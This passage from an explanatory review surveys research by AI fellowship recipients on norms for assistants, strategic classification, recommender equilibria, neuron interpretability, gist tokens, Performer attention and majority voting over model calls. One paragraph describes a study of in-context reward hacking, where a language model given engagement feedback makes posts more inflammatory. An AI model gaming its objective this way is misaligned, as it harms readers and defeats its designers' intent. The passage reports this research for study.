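This is a good reply to the charge of vagueness, but it doesn't settle whose idea of harmlessness should count. The paper suggests giving more weight to the people most exposed to a harm, and otherwise leaves the matter to negotiation. What people accept in a negotiation depends partly on their preferences, so preferences would still strongly influence the norms.

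*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty for any such proposal. It argues that systems based on optimisation can't respond to norms, because doing so requires keeping to certain boundaries whatever the gain from crossing them. Tan's paper offers a partial answer. Tan and co-authors also doubt that language models can learn reliable moral reasoning by imitation, and suggest combining the models with formal logics of duty and argument. They haven't shown that this works, and say considerable work remains. A developer might also be content with a system that reliably complies with norms, whether or not it responds to them in the philosophical sense.

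Under this proposal, the assistant would still use inverse planning to estimate what the user wants, and the norms would determine how it should act on that estimate.

Tan received a PhD from MIT in 2025 and joined the National University of Singapore (NUS) that August. According to NUS's *TAN Zhi Xuan* page, Tan's group studies the computational basis of human cooperation and norms in order to build AI systems that cooperate as well as people do. Tan also has a joint post at A*STAR, a Singapore research agency. The publications on its *Tan Zhi Xuan* page include two from 2025. One is the journal version of the paper on preferences, and the other applies a Bayesian model of other minds to language about knowledge and belief.

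### Strategic classification

Jagadeesan studies people who change their behaviour because a machine is monitoring them, which the people in Tan's experiments did not do. She wanted to develop theory for learning systems that accounts for their economic and social effects.

Strategic classification is the study of people who change their data to get a better decision from an algorithm. They may be gaming the system or, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out, trying to improve themselves. The standard model assumes that everyone knows the rule exactly and responds perfectly. Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 620, a loan is worth 50 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 1 per point. Everyone from 570 to 619 would move to 620, leaving a gap below the cutoff and a spike at it.

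Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that real data often look different. The distribution of American credit scores in 2003 was smooth, even though 620 was a common cutoff. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds them up to the next half star. In a field experiment in Kenya, participants earned a reward if an app classified them as high earners. Even those who could see the formula varied widely in their responses, though they tended to change their behavior in the direction it rewarded.

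The unrealistic assumption has practical consequences. In a simple version with one score and one cutoff, if any randomly chosen fraction of people never respond, a lender that keeps retraining its model will switch between two cutoffs indefinitely. A lender that relies on the standard model to choose the best cutoff will set it at least as high as it would under a broad range of other assumptions, so qualified applicants may have to spend more to be approved.

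Jagadeesan and colleagues proposed that each person responds to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. This smooths out the spike, guarantees that a rule exists that is stable in the sense that small changes don't improve it, and leads to a less strict cutoff. Their real-world evidence is stronger against the standard model than for this replacement, which they studied with proofs and simulations.

### Specialists and generalists

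Producers respond to algorithms as well. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt asked when a service such as Netflix or Spotify would lead producers to make different kinds of content rather than all make the same kind. The Open Phil AI Fellowship helped fund Jagadeesan's work on the paper.

In their model, each user and each piece of content is a vector, a list of non-negative numbers that might stand for drama and comedy. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the content's value to the user. The platform shows each user the content with the highest value to them. The direction of a content vector represents genre, and its length represents quality. A producer earns 1 for each user won and pays a one-time cost, which in the main examples is the vector's length raised to the power b.

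In a simple example, one user cares only about drama, (1, 0), and another only about comedy, (0, 1). One generalist can give both users a value of v by making (v, v), which has length √2 × v and costs 2^(b/2) × v^b. Two specialists can do the same by making (v, 0) and (0, v), for a total cost of 2 × v^b. With v = 1, the costs are as follows.

| b | One generalist | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|
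| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

Specialists cost less in total when b is above 2. Producers in the model compete for their own profit rather than to minimize total cost, but the paper's theorem gives the same threshold. The theorem is based on a comparison between the best single genre and the best mix of genres. Each option's score comes from raising the users' values to the power b, averaging over any mix, and multiplying the results for all users. A generalist of length 1 gives each user 1/√2 and scores 2^(−b). An even mix of two specialists gives each user an average of 1/2 and scores 1/4. An equilibrium in which everyone makes the same genre exists only if no mix scores higher, which here means b is at most 2.

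The threshold rises as users' tastes become more alike. For two equal-sized groups of users whose vectors are at an angle θ, it is 2 / (1 − cos θ), which is 2 for unrelated tastes, 4 at an angle of 60 degrees, and infinite for identical tastes. It does not depend on the number of producers.

Above the threshold, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that with two such groups of users and a finite number of producers, any equilibrium (under mild technical conditions) has infinitely many genres, not just the pure drama and pure comedy that the cost comparison suggests. Producers can't settle on fixed choices, because if two of them tie for a user, either can win that user by making slightly better content. They therefore choose at random, without knowing what the others will make. In the drama and comedy case with two producers, an even blend is the most likely choice and the pure genres are the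 least likely. Pure specialists appear only in the limit of infinitely many producers.

Specialisation can also raise profits, which competition on quality reduces to zero when everyone makes the same genre. With two producers, two users with unrelated tastes and b above 2, there is an equilibrium in which each producer expects a profit of 1 − 2/b. At b = 4, each wins one user on average, spends 0.5 and keeps 0.5. Users may get content closer to their tastes, but producers are under less pressure to make it good. The paper leaves open whether users gain overall.

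The researchers applied the theory to MovieLens, a public dataset of 100,000 ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. They used the ratings to estimate users' tastes, then calculated which genre producers would share and roughly when they would begin to specialise. Describing tastes with more dimensions generally lowered the threshold for specialisation, so a platform could encourage it by using more dimensions in its recommendation system. However, the researchers invented the production costs and did not observe real producers. The model also assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes, that users follow its recommendations, and that all producers have the same costs and earn the same amount per user.

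### Feedback loops, competition and safety

On her website, Jagadeesan says her later research examines competitive pressures among the companies, creators and users around machine learning systems. She also studied language models themselves in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), written with Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stated objective in a way the designers did not want, and it is "in-context" when it happens while the model is in use, without further training. For example, a model that writes posts and sees which ones attract attention might make each new post more inflammatory.

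*Safety vs. Performance* (2024) deals with competition between model developers. An established company has to keep its model's safety loss, a measure of how far the model falls short on safety, below a limit t. If D measures how much the safety and performance goals conflict, then even with unlimited data the company's performance loss is

(√D − √t)²

as long as t is no greater than D. With D = 1 and a limit of 0.25, the loss is 0.25. A newcomer with a looser limit of 0.64 could bring its loss down to 0.04 with enough data, so it could match the established company with much less. Safety requirements can therefore make it easier to enter the market, but in this example only because the newcomer is allowed to be less safe. The formula comes from a simplified statistical model, and real companies' safety and performance goals may not trade off so neatly.

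The online bibliography *Meena Jagadeesan* lists two papers from 2025. One is about when better technology leads to "disintermediation", the removal of middlemen from supply chains. The other is a position paper on mathematical models of how AI systems and their users shape one another, written with Sarah Dean, Evan Dong and Leqi Liu (a member of the fellowship's 2020 class).

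## What did Jesse Mu and Jared Quincy Davis contribute on explanation and computing cost?

Mu wanted to use language and communication to make models easier to interpret and better at generalising to situations unlike those in training. He had published a method for interpreting models the year before he won the fellowship.

### Explaining neurons

A neural network consists of many units called neurons, each of which outputs a number, its activation, for a given input. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) tried to describe in words which inputs give a neuron a high activation. An earlier method labelled each neuron with the one concept that fitted it best, such as "water". Mu and Andreas also allowed combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT.

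Their method needs a set of images in which people have already labelled objects, parts, colours and scenes. It runs the images through the network and records where the neuron fires, which they defined as the top 0.5% of its activations. It then scores each possible explanation:

score = area where the neuron fires and the explanation applies / area where at least one of these is true

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 regions of the images. "Water" covers 150 regions, 60 of which are among the 100, so the two together cover 190 regions and the score is 60/190, or 0.32. "Water and not blue" covers 90 regions and shares 55 with the neuron, so its score is 55/135, or 0.41. It is the better explanation, even though it shares five fewer regions with the neuron than "water" does, because it includes far fewer regions where the neuron doesn't fire.

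There are too many combinations to try, so the search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then adds another concept to each in every possible way, keeps the ten best again, and repeats this until the combinations reach a chosen length.

In a network that recognises scenes, the average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with combinations of up to ten. One neuron that the earlier method had labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, though not football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated things. Even the higher average score is low, and they acknowledged that much of the neurons' behaviour remained unexplained.

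They also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Here the concepts were mostly individual words, and many neurons had learned crude shortcuts. One neuron fired when the second sentence contained "nobody" and pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". Given that three women are preparing a meal, the model correctly accepted that the ladies are cooking. But when the researchers exploited the shortcut by changing the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true, the model called it a contradiction.

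The image network tended to be more accurate when neurons that were easier to explain fired (a correlation of 0.31), while the language model tended to be less accurate (−0.60). This is probably because a few words can fully describe a shortcut but not the reasoning that the language task requires. A clear explanation of a neuron therefore doesn't show that the model is reasoning well.

The method can only find concepts that people have labelled, and it misses any concept that the network spreads across several neurons. A high score shows that a neuron tends to be active when a concept is present, but not that the network uses the neuron to represent that concept.

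Researchers still work on such explanations, as in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025). But many interpretability researchers now study combinations of neurons instead, as Burns did with his probe. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Researchers still have to work out what each feature means, often by looking at the texts that activate it.

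### Language as a guide to exploration

Mu's next project used language during training. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for success. In a long task the agent may never succeed by chance, so researchers often add a bonus for exploring. But a bonus for visiting new places can mislead the agent. If its task is to make an omelette, it would earn the bonus by exploring the house, when it should stay in the kitchen and use the stove.

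In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) modified two existing exploration methods to use short messages from the game, such as "you kill the minotaur!". In one method, a teacher network sets goals that get harder as the agent improves. They had the teacher choose messages for the agent to trigger instead of map locations to reach. The other method rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and they added a bonus for unfamiliar messages.

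Across 13 tasks, language raised the average score by 47% for the teacher method and 85% for the other method. Most of the messages were useless for the task, and an agent that received a fixed reward for every message failed to learn. The researchers could also follow the training by reading the teacher's goals. In one task, the goals progressed from opening doors to picking up keys, and then to picking up the ball the agent had to find.

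The agents still did quite well when the researchers replaced each message with an arbitrary number. Real words improved the teacher method's score by a further 32% but made no significant difference to the other method. Language apparently helped mainly by putting many similar situations under one label. The agents also relied on accurate messages from the game, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

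### Gist tokens

Mu then worked on reducing the computation that language models need to process instructions. A company may put the same instructions before every user's question, and the model has to process them each time unless it can reuse its earlier work. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) trained models to compress the instructions into a single token.

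Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each token draw on information from other tokens. Mu and his co-authors inserted a special "gist" token after the instructions and blocked later tokens from attending to the instructions. The model could then follow the instructions only by storing what it needed in the gist token's activations. The change took about ten lines of code and required no more computation than ordinary training on instructions.

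The trained models could compress instructions that were not in their training data, on average from 26 tokens to one. Human raters compared the resulting answers with those of a model given the full instructions. They preferred the answers based on compressed instructions 52.3% of the time for LLaMA-7B and 40.6% of the time for FLAN-T5-XXL, where 50% would mean equal quality.

Compression cut the number of calculations by 40% compared with processing the full instructions each time. But many systems already save the activations for the full instructions, and compared with doing that, compression made LLaMA-7B only about 1% faster. The larger gain was in storage, since a developer could save 26 times as many prompts in the same memory.

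Compressing instructions into gist tokens lost some details. One model given compressed instructions to choose from a list of categories that included "Arts & Culture" answered "Culture". Another repeated itself for hundreds of tokens. Mu and colleagues advised developers to check carefully whether the savings justified the risk in their own applications. Gist tokens are also harder to interpret than written instructions because people can't read them.

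Mu received his PhD in 2023 and became a member of technical staff at Anthropic, according to a copy of his homepage. His LLMpeople profile, last reviewed in March 2026, still lists him there. His later publications include safety research on how people can get around a language model's safeguards.

### The Performer

According to Open Philanthropy, Davis asked what it would take to apply advances like those behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to real systems that keep changing and have many interacting parts. From the start, he concentrated on the computing and memory limits that stood in the way.

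The best-known example is the Performer, a kind of transformer that needs less computation. *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to make attention more efficient on long inputs. Davis, then at DeepMind, was one of eight equal contributors among the paper's 13 authors.

In ordinary attention, each token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The weight one token gives another depends on how well its query q matches the other's key k, and is proportional to exp(q · k), leaving out a scaling factor. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values. With L tokens there are L × L weights, so doubling the input's length quadruples the computation.

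The Performer avoids computing these weights one by one. It draws a random list of numbers, ω, and turns each query or key x into a feature:

feature(x) = exp(ω · x − |x|²/2)

Multiplying a query's feature by a key's feature gives a noisy estimate of exp(q · k). The estimate is right on average because the average of exp(ω · (q + k)) is exp(|q + k|²/2), and |q + k|² equals |q|² + |k|² + 2(q · k). The |q|² and |k|² terms cancel, leaving exp(q · k). Averaging over many random draws makes the estimate more precise. The researchers used 256 features by default.

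The Performer reduces computation by doing the multiplication in a different order. It first combines all the keys' features with the values into one small matrix, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the input. Each query then needs only that matrix, not a separate comparison with every key. The table compares the number of attention weights with the number of features for all the queries and keys.

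| Tokens | Attention weights | Feature values |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250,000 | 256,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 5.12 million |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 51.2 million |

At 500 tokens there is nothing to gain, but at 10,000 the features take up about a twentieth of the space.

Earlier random features used sines and cosines, which can be negative even though attention weights never are. These features were least accurate for weights near zero, which are very common, and the errors could make training collapse. The Performer's features are always positive, and their error shrinks as the weight approaches zero. Choosing random lists at right angles to one another reduces the error further.

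The researchers tested the Performer on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The models had to fill in missing amino acids, and the table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Model | Proteins similar to the training data | Unfamiliar protein families |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 33.3 | 25.1 |
| Performer approximating ordinary attention | 33.0 | 23.5 |
| Performer with a simpler function in place of exp | 36.1 | 24.1 |

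The approximation therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on familiar proteins and somewhat more on unfamiliar ones. The most accurate Performer on familiar proteins did not approximate ordinary attention. The Performer ran nearly as fast as a model whose attention step did no computation, and its running time grew almost in proportion to the length of the input. On chains of 8,192 tokens, a standard-size ordinary transformer ran out of memory. A smaller one levelled off at about 19% accuracy, while the Performer reached 24%, though the Performer's larger size may explain some of the difference.

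Chatbots generate text from left to right, so each token may draw only on earlier ones. This restriction is an obstacle to using the Performer in chatbots. *Efficient Transformers*, a 2020 survey, warned that training a Performer this way could be several times slower than training an ordinary transformer, because the Performer has to work through the text in order.

The Performer's random features did not become standard in large language models, but some models still use attention whose computation grows linearly with input length. Some released in 2025, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, combine layers of this linear attention with ordinary attention layers. The Performer has also influenced more specialised models. *Transformer Neural Processes* (2024) credits it with inspiring a new form of attention that accounts for distance.

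### Systems of many model calls

Davis later studied whether calling a model many times produces better answers. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024), Chen, Davis and colleagues examined systems that ask a model the same question repeatedly and take the most common answer. They found that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of calls increases.

Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often. On one fact-checking question, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 67% of the time, so with enough votes the right answer wins. On another, it gave the right answer 34% of the time and one wrong answer 56% of the time, so with enough votes the system is reliably wrong.

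Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with an 85% chance of a right answer on each call, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. If every question has two possible answers, majority voting gives these accuracies:

| Calls | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 62.2% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50% |

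With more calls, accuracy on easy questions rises quickly and then levels off, while accuracy on hard ones keeps falling. Chen and colleagues showed how to estimate the best number of calls from a small sample. They also found that accuracy rose and then fell in real tests, including on physics questions from a general-knowledge benchmark that Burns had helped create. Using a model to filter out answers it judged wrong before the vote did not prevent the decline.

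The experiments on real questions used only GPT-3.5 and multiple-choice formats, and the results apply to voting rather than to repeated calls in general. If the model gets a question right 34% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one right answer about 98% of the time. A reliable checker could find that answer, even though a vote would probably not select it. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, cites both this paper and *Networks of Networks* (2024), in which Davis and others applied ideas from complexity theory to designing such systems.

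### Foundry and Mithril

In 2022, Davis founded Foundry to make computing power easier to get by renting out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems, over the internet. As a PhD student, he had used a shared spreadsheet to book time on Stanford's GPUs, according to TWIML's *Jared Quincy Davis*. In *Introducing Foundry*, Davis (2024) announced $80 million in funding and a mission to make the world's computing capacity "universally accessible and useful".

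Foundry became Mithril in August 2025. *Mithril Arrives Expanding Omnicloud AI Compute Platform Trusted by Cursor*, a company press release carried by Futu News, lists the coding company Cursor, LG AI Research and the Arc Institute among Mithril's customers. It reports that usage grew more than 550% in a year and that a new service for large batches of work offered two to five times the value for money.

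### Did capability research fit the fellowship?

The case against funding research like Davis's is that it mainly makes AI more capable. Developers can put their savings on computation toward larger models or more calls to existing ones. If advanced AI is dangerous and people need time to prepare for it, faster progress leaves them less time. Davis wanted faster progress, and none of the work described here directly addresses the risk that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals.

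But reducing the computation AI needs also helps people outside AI companies. Choromanski and colleagues hoped that the Performer would help biologists predict how proteins interact and eventually design vaccines. Safety researchers need computing power too, and Davis chairs a non-profit that tries to close gaps in access to it, according to TWIML. One student also probably has little effect on the pace of AI. The Performer came out before the fellowship began, so Open Philanthropy is not responsible for it.

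Open Philanthropy left the judgement to the fellows, and planned gatherings once or twice a year where they could discuss their research. This is reasonable for a funder that doesn't know which research will matter, but researchers are likely to overrate the benefits of their own field, and the fellowship's loose conditions did little to correct for that.

Davis's research fitted the broad criteria of 2021, but whether it made a catastrophe less likely depends on who uses the more efficient computation and for what. The same is largely true of some of Mu's research. His paper on neurons is the closest of the three to safety, but it came before the fellowship. The two that acknowledge the fellowship's support are mainly about making agents learn better and reducing the computation that prompts require.
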